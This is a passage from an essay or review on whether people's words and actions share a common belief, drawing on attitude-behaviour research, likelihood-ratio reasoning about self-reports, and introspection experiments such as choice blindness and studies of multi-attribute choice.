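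These figures probably understate how often people's words and actions agree in everyday life. Researchers study exercise and condom use because people so often fail to do what they intend, through temptation, forgetfulness or embarrassment. Nobody has measured how often people who say the milk is in the refrigerator look for it there. This lack of data also limits the argument for belief, because its most convincing examples of integrated behaviour are of this everyday kind.

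The figures also make the defenders' case look stronger than it is. Many of the studies measured what people had done by asking them, so they compared one statement with another. Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner examined this in a 2001 review of 185 studies. Intentions, together with people's sense of how much control they had, accounted for 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 21% when somebody else had observed or recorded it. Agreement is weaker when the measure is nonverbal, but most of it remains.

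Some of the null results that Nisbett and Wilson collected may also be weaker than they looked. *On the Congruity Between Internal States and Action* re-examines experiments on attribution and dissonance and concludes that changes in self-reports matched changes in behaviour more often than earlier reviewers had indicated, and that experiments with no measure of behaviour regularly found effects on self-reports. The behaviour itself may interfere with the reports. Suppose a false heartbeat has made a man less afraid of snakes, and the experimenter then has him walk up to a live boa constrictor before asking how frightened he is. The walk may have brought the fear back, or stopped him from drawing the conclusion that would have reduced it. His report would then accurately describe a fear that had changed since he set out. This is a conjecture about any given experiment, but experimenters could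 test it by asking half the participants before they approach the snake.

### Asking about the right act

Much of the improvement since Wicker's review comes from better questions. In 1977 Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that a measure of someone's attitude should match the behaviour it is meant to predict in action, target, setting and time. LaPiere's letter failed badly by this standard because it named a group but specified nothing else about the visit.

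Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested the idea in a study published in 1979. They asked 244 women about their attitudes and found out two years later whether the women had since used the contraceptive pill.

| What the question was about | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

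A woman can approve of birth control but not take the pill because she is hoping for a baby or prefers another method. Her general opinion influences whether she takes it only in combination with her other beliefs and desires, as folk psychology predicts. A researcher who had asked only about birth control would therefore have wrongly concluded that the women's opinions had almost nothing to do with what they did. A woman's answer to the more exact question already reflects her other beliefs and desires, because she has to weigh them to give it. Similarly, asking someone whether she minds getting wet is a poor way to predict whether she will take an umbrella today.

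Low correlations between speech and action also arise because any single act depends partly on accident, such as whether the umbrella is by the door. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random. If one belief completely determined both the answer and the act apart from random variation, the highest expected correlation would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a questionnaire with a reliability of .8 and a single act with a reliability of .3, that is about .49. So a correlation well below 1 is not evidence that speech and action have separate causes.

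The answer to an exact question may be little more than a description of a habit. A woman who has taken the pill for years and expects to continue can predict her behaviour from her record, just as her doctor could. The last figure in the table doesn't show how much of the agreement came from women like her.

### Agreement without a shared belief

Stich can accept all these correlations, since two stores that share information could also produce them. Suppose the contents of each store correlate at .73 with the shared information, and nothing else connects the stores. Speech and action will then correlate at .73 × .73, or about .53, which is the average Sheeran found for intentions. Higher correlations would only show that the contents of the stores matched the shared information more closely.

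A speech system that makes up explanations after the event would also produce agreement between what people say and what they do. If a woman picks up an umbrella for no reason she knows of, such a system could detect the umbrella and produce the explanation "I think it's going to rain." The better the system was at explaining her actions, the more reasonable she would sound. People also revise their opinions to fit what they have done. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a psychology textbook chapter on opentextbc.ca, is about this effect. An observer who compares what people say with what they did last week may therefore be measuring how well they have adjusted their opinions to their actions.

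These two explanations are plausible and fit much of the everyday agreement between words and actions. But to keep up with speech, the nonverbal store must also keep up with the conclusions that people reach by reasoning. Suppose the woman reads on Monday that her bus stop has moved to outside the bakery, and hears on Tuesday that the bakery is now on Mill Street. On Wednesday she tells her sister that the stop is on Mill Street and walks there herself. If she has two stores, each must have kept both facts and combined them, because nobody had told her the stop was on Mill Street. A second store that could do this for everything people talk about would be almost a copy of the first. The brain may contain such a copy, but that claim would need some evidence.

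### What would tell them apart

The useful cases are those in which the three accounts predict different things.

| Observation | One shared belief or intention | Two stores with shared information | Speech that explains action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions agree in familiar situations | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Two people with the same information and history reach different conclusions | Each acts on the conclusion she states | What each says is no guide to what she does | What each says beforehand is no guide to what she does |
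| Someone states an arbitrary plan and later has the chance to carry it out | She usually carries it out | She does so only by chance, unless her words reach the other store | She does so only by chance |
| An argument changes what someone says | Her actions change too | Her actions change only if the argument reaches both stores | Her actions need not change |

The arbitrary plan is the most revealing case. Suppose an experimenter asks a woman to choose one of ten coat hooks in a building she has never visited. She says she will use the seventh, and a week later she hangs her coat on it. Nothing she has seen or heard favoured the seventh hook, so shared information doesn't explain why her action matched her words. She had no habit to go by, and she named the hook in advance, so she wasn't explaining something she had already done. Fodor's trip to the airport shares some of these features,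 although an invitation to lecture also gives a person reasons to turn up.

Stich could say that her nonverbal store picked up the plan when she heard herself announce it. If so, her statement led to the action, and its content determined which hook she used. The verbal store would then guide her actions through her voice, or through silent speech if she kept the plan to herself. A state that does this influences both speech and action, as the same-state assumption requires. To keep the stores separate, Stich would have to predict that people don't carry out such plans, but in everyday life they often do.

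Some experiments come close to this case. In 1997 Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and post it within two days. They had half the students decide exactly when and where they would write it. About seven in ten of these students sent it on time, compared with about a third of the rest. Both groups had received the same assignment, so putting a plan into words seems to have made the difference. The result would be stronger evidence if the experimenters had been able to observe whether each student wrote the report at the time and place she had named.

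Reviews of other research provide similar evidence. Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood found in 1998 that past behaviour is the better predictor of things people do often and in the same surroundings, while stated intentions better predict things they do rarely or in changing circumstances. If the speech system merely described people's habits, stated intentions would predict behaviour best where habits were strongest. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by about two thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another, and behaviour shifted by about one third. This is weaker evidence against two stores, because a persuasive message could have reached both. It also shows that a change in intention can be followed by a much smaller change in behaviour.

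Some results fit Stich's picture better. In the puzzle experiment by Wilson, Hull and Johnson, asking people to think about their reasons affected what they said about the puzzle but not how much they played with it. They were reporting a liking rather than a plan, and a person can't make up her mind to like something the way she can decide on a coat hook. The evidence for a shared source of speech and action is strongest for plans and ordinary facts. It is much weaker for likings and fears, so an observer who wants to know whether someone is afraid of snakes has good reason to watch her as well as ask.

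## When does a separate cause make a report worthless as evidence?

A falling barometer is good evidence of rain even though neither causes the other, because low pressure tends to cause both. Similarly, what a woman says could be evidence of what guides her actions, even if Stich was right that her words and actions have separate causes. Separate causes would make her reports worthless as evidence only if she would be just as likely to make them without the state that guides her actions.

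### The likelihood ratio

In this calculation, "belief" means the state that guides what a person does. The strength of her report as evidence depends on how likely she would be to make it if she had the belief, and how likely if she didn't. The first chance divided by the second is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(report | belief) ÷ P(report | no belief)

The vertical bar means "given". An observer starts with some probability that she has the belief, called the prior, and turns it into odds by dividing it by the probability that she doesn't. A prior of 0.5 gives odds of 1. Once she has made the report, the observer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

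A report is evidence for a belief if the speaker is more likely to make it when she holds the belief than when she doesn't, and evidence against the belief if she is less likely to. It is worthless only if the two chances are equal. Someone who always says the opposite of what she thinks is therefore as informative as someone who is always honest, provided the observer knows which she is. The number of systems in her head matters only if it affects one of the two chances.

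Suppose the woman with the umbrella expects rain on 50 mornings out of 100, and an observer wants to know whether this morning is one of them. She says "I think it's going to rain." The table gives invented chances for three ways her mind might work.

| Where her words come from | Chance she says it if she expects rain | Chance she says it if she doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she expects rain, once she has said it |
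|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief itself | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| A separate system that shares some information | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| A separate system that shares none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, she says it on 35 of the 50 mornings when she expects rain and on 15 of the other 50. She therefore says it on 50 mornings in total, and she expects rain on 35 of those, a proportion of 0.7. In the third row, she says it on 30 mornings of each kind, so hearing it doesn't help the observer work out whether she expects rain.

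The probability that she expects rain, given her report, also depends on the prior. If she expected rain on only 10 mornings in 100, even the chances in the first row would produce 9 true reports and 9 false ones, so a report would raise the probability only from 0.1 to 0.5.

Reports can often match a person's beliefs without being useful evidence of them. In a very wet town, a woman might expect rain on nine mornings out of ten and say "I think it's going to rain" every morning as a greeting. Her words would match her belief 90% of the time, but nobody could learn from them on which mornings she didn't expect rain.

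### How a separate system could be informative

Two unconnected stores could produce the chances in the second row. Suppose the sky is dark on half of all mornings. The woman's verbal store represents rain on 90% of dark mornings and 10% of bright ones. Her nonverbal store, which guides her actions, represents it on 75% of dark mornings and 25% of bright ones. When the nonverbal store represents rain, the sky is dark three times out of four, so the chance that she says it will rain is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. When it doesn't, the chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.3.

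If the stores were more accurate, each getting the sky right 95% of the time, the chances would be about 0.9 and 0.1, as in the first row. Her reports would then be as useful as if the belief itself had produced them.

But this holds only for an observer who hasn't seen the sky. If he can see that it is dark, he already knows that her nonverbal store has a 75% chance of representing rain, and with two stores that chance is the same whatever she says. If her words came from the nonverbal store, they would help him tell whether this was one of the 75% of dark mornings when it represents rain. So a separate cause makes a report worthless to somebody who already has all the information that the two systems share. People are rarely in that position, because they mostly ask others what they think when they don't know what the others have seen, heard and remembered.

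### Adding what she does

Suppose the observer also watches the woman leave the house. The chance that she takes her umbrella is 0.8 if she expects rain and 0.2 if she doesn't, a ratio of 4. Her words come from the separate system in the second row of the table.

On 35 of the 50 mornings when she expects rain, she says it will rain, and on 28 of those she also takes the umbrella. On the other 50 mornings, she says it will rain 15 times and takes the umbrella on 3 of those. If she does both, the probability that she expects rain is 28 out of 31, or about 0.90. If she says it will rain but leaves the umbrella at home, the probability is 7 out of 19, or about 0.37.

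The second result is below 0.5, but her words still raised it. If the observer had only seen her leave without the umbrella, he would have put the probability at 0.2. An observer who ignores what people say whenever they act differently therefore discards evidence.

These figures come from multiplying the two ratios, 2.3 and 4. Multiplying them is valid only if her words and her behaviour are independent given her belief. This means that, once he knows whether she expects rain, learning what she said does not change the chance that she takes the umbrella.

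Dark clouds influence both her words and her actions, but this need not break the condition. If the clouds lead her to take the umbrella only through the state that guides her, an observer who knows that state can't predict her action any better by also knowing about the clouds. This is true even if the clouds affect her words by another route, so having two stores does not by itself prevent the observer from multiplying the ratios.

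The problem arises when a common cause affects both speech and action without going through the belief. Suppose her husband often calls out "Rain today!" and hands her the umbrella. Half asleep, she says she thinks so too and takes it, whether or not she expects rain. He looks at the same sky, so he does this more often on mornings when she expects rain. Her words and her behaviour could each have the same chances as before. But if they coincide as often as those chances allow, she will both say it and take the umbrella on 35 of the mornings when she expects rain and on 10 of the others, rather than 3. The probability that she expects rain is then 35 out of 45, or about 0.78. An observer who multiplied the ratios and got 0.90 would have counted the husband's influence twice. The umbrella alone would have given a probability of 0.8, so her words would have added nothing.

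The same thing can happen when people explain their actions afterwards, because whatever caused the action then helps to cause the remark as well.

### Why independent methods are worth more

Scientists rely on the same condition when they try to confirm a result by several methods. Robustness, which Jenson used to argue against belief, comes from the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981). His *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* requires the methods to be at least partly independent. Testing for robustness involves finding such methods, looking for what they agree on, working out the conditions under which they agree, and explaining any failures. If each of *m* independent methods fails with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *pᵐ*, which soon becomes very small as *m* grows. On mornings when the woman doesn't expect rain, her words mislead the observer 30% of the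 time and the umbrella misleads him 20% of the time. If the two are independent, both mislead him only 6% of the time, compared with 20% with her husband's prompting.

The standard example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist. He described thirteen ways to determine Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, gives some of the values available by late 1908. In units of 10²³, they were:

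- between 4.3 and 9.6 from the charge of the electron;
- 6.1 and 7.7 from two calculations based on the radiation of hot bodies;
- between 6.2 and 7.7 from radioactivity;
- 7.05 from Perrin's own measurements of how tiny particles spread out at different heights in a liquid.

The modern value is about 6.02, so the agreement was rough. It was still impressive, because if molecules didn't exist, there would be no reason to expect similar numbers from calculations about electrons, hot bodies and particles in a liquid.

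Coko points out that the methods were independent in two ways. They relied on different theoretical assumptions, and most of the researchers worked at the same time without knowing each other's results, so they could not have adjusted their figures to match. Witnesses to a crime are more convincing if they have not talked to each other. A psychologist who wants independent evidence about someone's beliefs could question the person one day and, on another, have an assistant who doesn't know the answers watch how the person acts.

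Philosophers disagree about how much Perrin's case depended on the agreement between his methods. Robert Hudson thinks Perrin had one very reliable method and used it to check the others. Bas van Fraassen holds that Perrin established only a way of measuring an important quantity in the theory, not that molecules exist. Even if Hudson is wrong about Perrin, one good method can be better evidence than several poor ones that agree.

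Wimsatt also describes a case in which agreement between models was very weak evidence. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups rather than individuals), and nearly all of them implied that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could have large effects. When he went back to the models, which had seemed independent, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five.

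Partly separate causes of speech and action can therefore be an advantage. If a single mechanism turned the woman's beliefs into both speech and action, one fault in it could make both misleading, and their agreement would not reveal the fault. If speech and action have separate mechanisms, the same fault is less likely to affect both. But this helps only if both mechanisms start from the same belief, or from states that reliably match. Stich's two stores also have separate mechanisms, and the dispute is over whether the stores match.

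### False or merely uninformative

Evidence against a report can either give a reason to think the report is false or remove the reason for believing it. The philosopher Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, illustrates both with an ornithologist, Herbert, who tells someone that not all swans are white. A reason to think that all swans *are* white would count against what Herbert said, and Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater. If a reliable friend instead says that Herbert is incompetent, Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. It removes the listener's reason for believing Herbert but gives her no reason to think all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

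Rebutting evidence can lower the probability that the woman expects rain to below the prior, as when she left the umbrella at home and it fell to 0.37. Undercutting evidence instead changes the likelihood ratio of her report. If the observer had put the probability at 0.9 and then learned that she says "I think it's going to rain" equally often whether or not she expects rain, he should go back to 0.5 but would have no reason to go lower.

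Undercutting can also be partial. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* includes reduced support for a belief, as well as the loss of a justification, in the strict sense of defeat. An observer who learns that the woman's words come from a separate system with some shared information should lower his confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, which is still well above his confidence before he heard her report.

Finding that speech has its own cause is at most undercutting evidence. It may be a reason to give the woman's report less weight, but it is no reason to think she doesn't expect rain. The same is true of most experiments on false explanations, including the stocking study. The snake experiment comes closer to rebutting evidence, since people who still said they were afraid went nearer to the snake, but fear is only one of the things that affect how close someone will go.

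### What the calculation takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the woman's words and her umbrella are both evidence of a single state, which she either has or lacks. Stich denied this. Wimsatt observes that when two methods disagree, they may have been measuring different things. If the woman has two stores and they conflict, 0.37 can be the probability that her nonverbal store represents rain, but we can't use a likelihood ratio to decide whether that state should be called a "belief".

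The calculation also treats belief as all or nothing, although someone can be only fairly sure that it will rain. It leaves out the possibility that she may change her mind on the way to the door.

The chances are also hard to measure. To find out how often the woman says "I think it's going to rain" when she doesn't expect it, a researcher needs another way to tell what she expects. Watching her is also an imperfect method, and the two methods together give too little information. Words and umbrella can occur in four combinations, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the researcher has three independent figures from which to work out five unknowns: how often she expects rain, and two chances for each method. A third independent measure, such as how quickly she reacts to words about rain, would give seven figures and seven unknowns. That is just enough to estimate the chances, but not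 enough to test whether a single state lies behind the measures. The problem is easier when an experimenter has a record of what the person saw or chose and can compare it with what she says.

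## How accurate are people about their own thoughts and choices?

Some experiments compare what people say about themselves with a record, such as a list of their choices, a diary, or the photograph they pointed at a few seconds earlier. In some of these experiments people describe themselves almost perfectly, but in others they explain choices they never made.

### A hundred choices between homes

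Nisbett and Bellows tested what people knew about their judgments of a job applicant by comparing averages, which can hide what an individual knows about herself. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared each person's report with that person's own choices. People chose between 100 pairs of imaginary rental homes, using a table that described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. After all 100 choices, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. In another version, people chose between real films with different ratings for attributes such as plot and dialogue, then had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

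To find out how much each attribute had really mattered, the researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight, *w*, and a home's value to her is

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 and 0.2, is worth 0.715 to her. A small home with a good kitchen, scoring 0.4 and 0.9, is worth 0.48, so she will probably take the large one. If her weights were the other way round, she would probably take the small one. Many sets of weights would explain a single choice, but far fewer would explain a hundred, and a computer can find the set that fits best.

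People often take shortcuts when they choose. They may look at only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or notice which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants weighed the attributes in the way the equation describes. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they could have mistaken a correct report for a wrong one. Morris and colleagues therefore also fitted models of the shortcuts.

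For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices. They also showed some of these people's choices to observers, who had to guess the weights. The observers earned more money for accurate guesses, but the people who had made the choices received nothing extra for reporting their weights accurately.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
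|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for people's own reports | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Average correlation for observers' guesses | .63 | not tested | .32 |
| People who correctly reported which shortcuts they had used | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have produced about 17% in the last row of the table. The correlations surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 of them, and they predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted more.

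The experiment tests causal reports, because a rating is accurate only if the attribute influenced the person's choices to that degree. But "I cared about size" is also a statement of what the person wanted, and the wants people reported were mostly the ones that guided their choices, as the same-state assumption predicts. The observers' results also count against the idea that a separate speech system detects what a person does and then produces an explanation for it, because such a system should be no more accurate than a stranger who watched the same choices.

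People might guess the causes of their own choices better than observers do because they have other information about themselves. A woman who was once miserable in a tiny flat could remember this and infer that size affected her choice. Morris and colleagues think such self-knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers guessed no better when they were demographically similar to the person whose choices they saw. But two people of the same age and sex can want very different homes, so demographic similarity is a weak test. It would be better to use the person's spouse or a close friend as the observer.

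Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of that variation must be noise, since each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes. Accuracy also depended on which shortcuts people used, how well the models fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions, but together these explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the measured personal characteristics, including how much insight people felt they had, predicted who would be accurate. A listener who knows only how accurate people are on average therefore doesn't know what likelihood ratio to use for a particular speaker.

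### Five weeks of moods

Wilson obtained a much less flattering result in a 1982 study with Laser and Stone. Students recorded their mood every day for five weeks, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather, how long they had slept and how they were getting on with friends. At the end, they estimated how closely each of these was related to their mood, and the researchers calculated the true relationships from the diaries. Other students, who didn't know the participants and hadn't seen their diaries, estimated the same relationships for a typical student.

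The diarists were moderately accurate, but the strangers were about as accurate despite knowing far less about the diarists' lives. For example, many diarists believed that their mood depended on how much they had slept the night before, but the diaries showed almost no connection.

The estimates are causal reports, or close to it, since the students were judging what their moods depended on. But the diaries consist of content reports such as "I feel cheerful today." This well-known evidence against self-knowledge therefore depends on people knowing how they feel, because the researchers needed accurate mood reports to find the true relationships and compare them with the estimates.

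The students also had a harder task than the people choosing homes. A student would have to remember about 35 nights and the days that followed them to discover that sleep makes no difference to her mood, while a woman who picks a home for its size only has to remember what she was looking at.

### Saying what is on one's mind

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) had already proposed a theory that would explain such differences. They argue that psychologists who record what people say need a theory of how people produce their answers, just as physicists who weigh things need at least a rough theory of how a balance works.

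Ericsson and Simon theorize that people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at the time. People can put these things into words as they occur to them, and may remember some of them later, though with gaps. If someone is asked about a thing they never attended to, they have no memory of it to consult and must work out a likely answer. Ericsson and Simon think this is how people come to give inaccurate reports like those Nisbett and Wilson collected.

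A woman multiplying 17 by 6 in her head might say "sixty… forty-two… a hundred and two." Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report, according to how much she has to do to turn her thoughts into words:

- **Level 1.** She says words that are already in her mind, as in the multiplication.
- **Level 2.** She has to translate something that isn't in words, such as a mental picture of the route to the station.
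- **Level 3.** She also has to select information or work something out. A driver does this if a researcher asks him to call out every hazard, and so does anyone who has to give reasons for what she is doing.

Ericsson and Simon predict that talking will change the course of a person's thinking only if she has to report things she would not otherwise have attended to. In a later article, they reviewed evidence that people can sometimes think aloud without changing the course of their thoughts. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed a task. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence, so explaining had changed how they did the task.

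These results show that speaking need not disturb thinking, but they don't show that what people say is accurate. Ericsson and Simon suggest checking accuracy by looking at the specific details people report. Someone who says she solved a puzzle by breaking it into smaller problems may just be giving an answer that sounds sensible. But if she immediately names a particular smaller problem that was relevant and fits the rest of what she did, it is hard to see how she could have named it without remembering it.

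Thinking aloud tests the content of thoughts rather than their causes, but it requires less of a person than an ordinary content report. The woman says "forty-two", not "I am now thinking of forty-two", so she needs no opinion about her own mind. Even Carruthers could accept her words as good evidence, because on his theory people have direct access to their silent speech. The psychologist listening to her, rather than the woman herself, concludes that the 42 helped to produce the 102.

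The theory fits the contrast between homes and moods fairly well. The people choosing homes had the attributes in front of them each time, and many could follow a simple rule, such as taking the larger home, and recall it later. The diarists could attend to their tiredness and their mood, but they could not attend to the relationship between the two on any one day.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

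Short-term memory should make reports most reliable when a person explains a choice she made a few seconds ago. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test such explanations:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women. Behind each photograph he has hidden a copy of the other one.
2. The participant points to the face he finds more attractive.
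3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the face he rejected, and the experimenter asks him why he chose it.

Each of 120 people saw 15 pairs of women's faces, and the experimenters switched the faces in three of the pairs. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Including everything they said in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different.

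Three judges who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations for switched faces just as detailed, emotional and certain as those for faces people had chosen. Some participants gave reasons that could not have influenced them, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others described the face they had actually picked, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn. Fiala and Nichols had suggested that people tend to be hesitant when they make up an explanation, but these participants were no less certain when they did so.

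When a man is shown the face he turned down as if he had picked it, and says "I chose her because of her dark hair," his causal report is false. It also implies a false content report, that he preferred this face a moment ago. But if he now says "I like her," he may be right. Johansson, Hall and others tested this in 2014 by having people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. After a switch they hadn't noticed, people became more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people later rated the faces one by one, and their ratings had shifted toward the ones they had been led to think they chose.

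The effect extends to politics. Before the Swedish election of 2010, Hall and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a survey about election issues and asked them to explain the altered answers. People noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and nearly half then said they would consider voting for the other coalition. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that shifts in political attitudes caused this way could last at least a week.

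In the 2014 choice blindness experiment, the switch affected both what people said about a face and which face they chose next. Their new reports were therefore a fair guide to their new choices and misleading only about their original ones, so choice blindness is not evidence that speech and action have separate causes.

Some participants may also have known about the switch and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and switched 8 of their 30 choices. People objected to 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the switches and showed them all the pairs, participants picked out 84% of the switched ones and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others. Pupils widen when a person is surprised, and participants' pupils had widened at switched pictures even when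 they said nothing.

Ten of the 41 participants never objected to the wrong pictures. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they knew they hadn't chosen, so those eight were not confabulating.

When asked only whether they had noticed something special, 30 of the 41 people mentioned the wrong pictures before the researchers had explained anything. This is better evidence that they noticed the switches than their pupils or the memory test, because a person's pupils can widen without her realising that anything is wrong, and once she knows about the switches she can find them by remembering which pictures she liked.

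According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, Johansson said that his participants were not just keeping quiet about the switch, and that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real. His finding and that of Grassi and colleagues could both be correct. Grassi and colleagues switched more pictures and used no sleight of hand, whereas someone who has just been handed a photograph has good reason to think it is the one they pointed at. The 13% in the original experiment is a poor measure of how often people lose track of what they chose, because it probably reflects how often they object to a well-concealed switch.

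### Errors about current experience

People can misremember even a choice they made a few seconds ago. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that they also make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect on it calmly and at length.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is peripheral vision. Many people think they see a wide area clearly, with some blurring toward the edges. He invites them to take a playing card without looking at it, hold it out to one side and move it slowly inward while looking straight ahead. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can tell what it is. In his other examples, people disagree about whether emotions are entirely bodily feelings, whether all joy has something in common, and whether thinking feels like anything beyond the images and feelings that come with it. Unless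 people's minds differ a great deal, some of those who have considered these questions carefully must be wrong.

Only the playing card example provides an independent measure, of what people can identify at the edge of their vision. A defender of introspection could say that the whole scene does seem clear to them, and that they are wrong only about how much they can make out. For emotion and thought, the disagreement suggests that somebody is mistaken, but we can't tell who from it.

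*Cognitive Phenomenology*, a post on the Brains blog, takes a position between complete trust in introspection and Schwitzgebel's pessimism. It holds that people can learn about the observable side of their experience through introspection, but not about its underlying nature. This would help explain the disagreement about thought, since two people could both notice that they are thinking about rain and still disagree about what thinking is.

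Schwitzgebel's examples concern what experience is like, not what someone believes or why she acted. A woman may not know whether expecting rain feels like anything and still be right that she expects it. Schwitzgebel also thinks people know the world around them better than their own experience. If so, she is more likely to be right when she says "It's going to rain" than when she describes how the clouds look to her.

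The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that people are often wrong about what their experience is generally like, but thinks they can describe particular moments well if someone asks them properly. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random. They note what was in their experience just before the beep, and within a day he interviews them about that moment only, not about its causes or what they are usually like. They improve at describing these moments with practice. Some people who were sure they always think in words have found hardly any words in their samples.

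In their 2007 book *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman together in this way. They still disagreed at the end about how much to believe her. Schwitzgebel worries that a careful interview may make a person's answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

In 2016, Hurlburt and others compared people's descriptions with their brain activity by sounding the beeper while five people lay in a brain scanner. A region that processes sound was more active at moments they described as speaking silently to themselves, and less active when they did so on request. This suggests the descriptions corresponded to something real, although five people is a very small sample.

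In a 2013 study, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues combined the card trick with careful interviewing. For some choices, an expert interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had made the choice. With that help, they detected 80% of the switches. Describing a choice also fixes the chosen face in memory, so this is better evidence that interviews help people remember what they chose than that interviews reveal why they chose it.

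It is easiest to show that training in introspection works when someone other than the participant knows the right answer. In 2004 Schwitzgebel cautiously defended the methods of Edward Titchener, who trained students in introspection around 1900. One of Titchener's exercises used difference tones. When two loud notes sound together, for instance at 1,000 and 1,200 vibrations a second, a listener may hear a faint third note at 200. Beginners often miss it. An instructor can calculate the third note's pitch and use it to check whether a student has learned to hear the note, but nobody can do a similar calculation for what joy should feel like.

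### Delay, question, attention and plausible mistakes

Delay by itself matters less than one might expect. The people choosing homes had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so they had been choosing for more than ten minutes when they gave their reports. They did well because repeating the same kind of choice gave them many chances to notice what they were doing. The people in the card trick made each choice once and explained it within seconds.

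How accurate people seem depends on what they are asked about. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* compared doctors' ratings of seven considerations with their choices between hypothetical cases. In the ratings, each consideration received between about 13% and 16% of the total importance. In the choices, safety for the fetus accounted for 71%. The ratings and the choices answer different questions, so this gap is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge. A doctor can truthfully say that the patient's ability to pay matters and still choose the safer drug in nearly every case where the drugs differ in safety. Safety's share in the choices also depends on how dangerous the researchers made the worst drug. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about the choices they had just made. Ericsson and Simon likewise recommend asking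 what someone thought on a particular occasion instead of "How did you do these tasks?"

A report can also look inaccurate because the measure it is compared with is poor. In the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), 471 people each made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% of them named the attribute that had most influenced their choices, when guessing would have given about 11%. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much weight a person gives to each of nine attributes, and Farber found no systematic strategy in the choices of more than half of the participants. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because simulations had shown that they needed a large number. If the estimated weights are mostly noise, even people who know exactly what influenced their choices will score close to chance.

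Attention probably helped the people choosing homes, since the researchers told them at the start to notice how they chose. People may be less accurate about influences they never meant to allow. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 common biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate toward it. People's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its actual influence at between .3 and .45, well below the figures for homes but higher than one would expect from Nisbett and Wilson. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can even introspect three visual biases. These are all causal reports, and they suggest that people notice some influences they had no reason to look for.

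People are most likely to explain themselves wrongly when a false explanation is plausible and easy to find. In the card trick, they could find one in the card they were holding. A shopper asked why she chose one of several identical pairs of stockings can mention the knit, and many people believe that poor sleep makes a person irritable. When people chose homes, the obvious explanation was usually right, because someone who thinks of herself as wanting space will tend to choose large homes.

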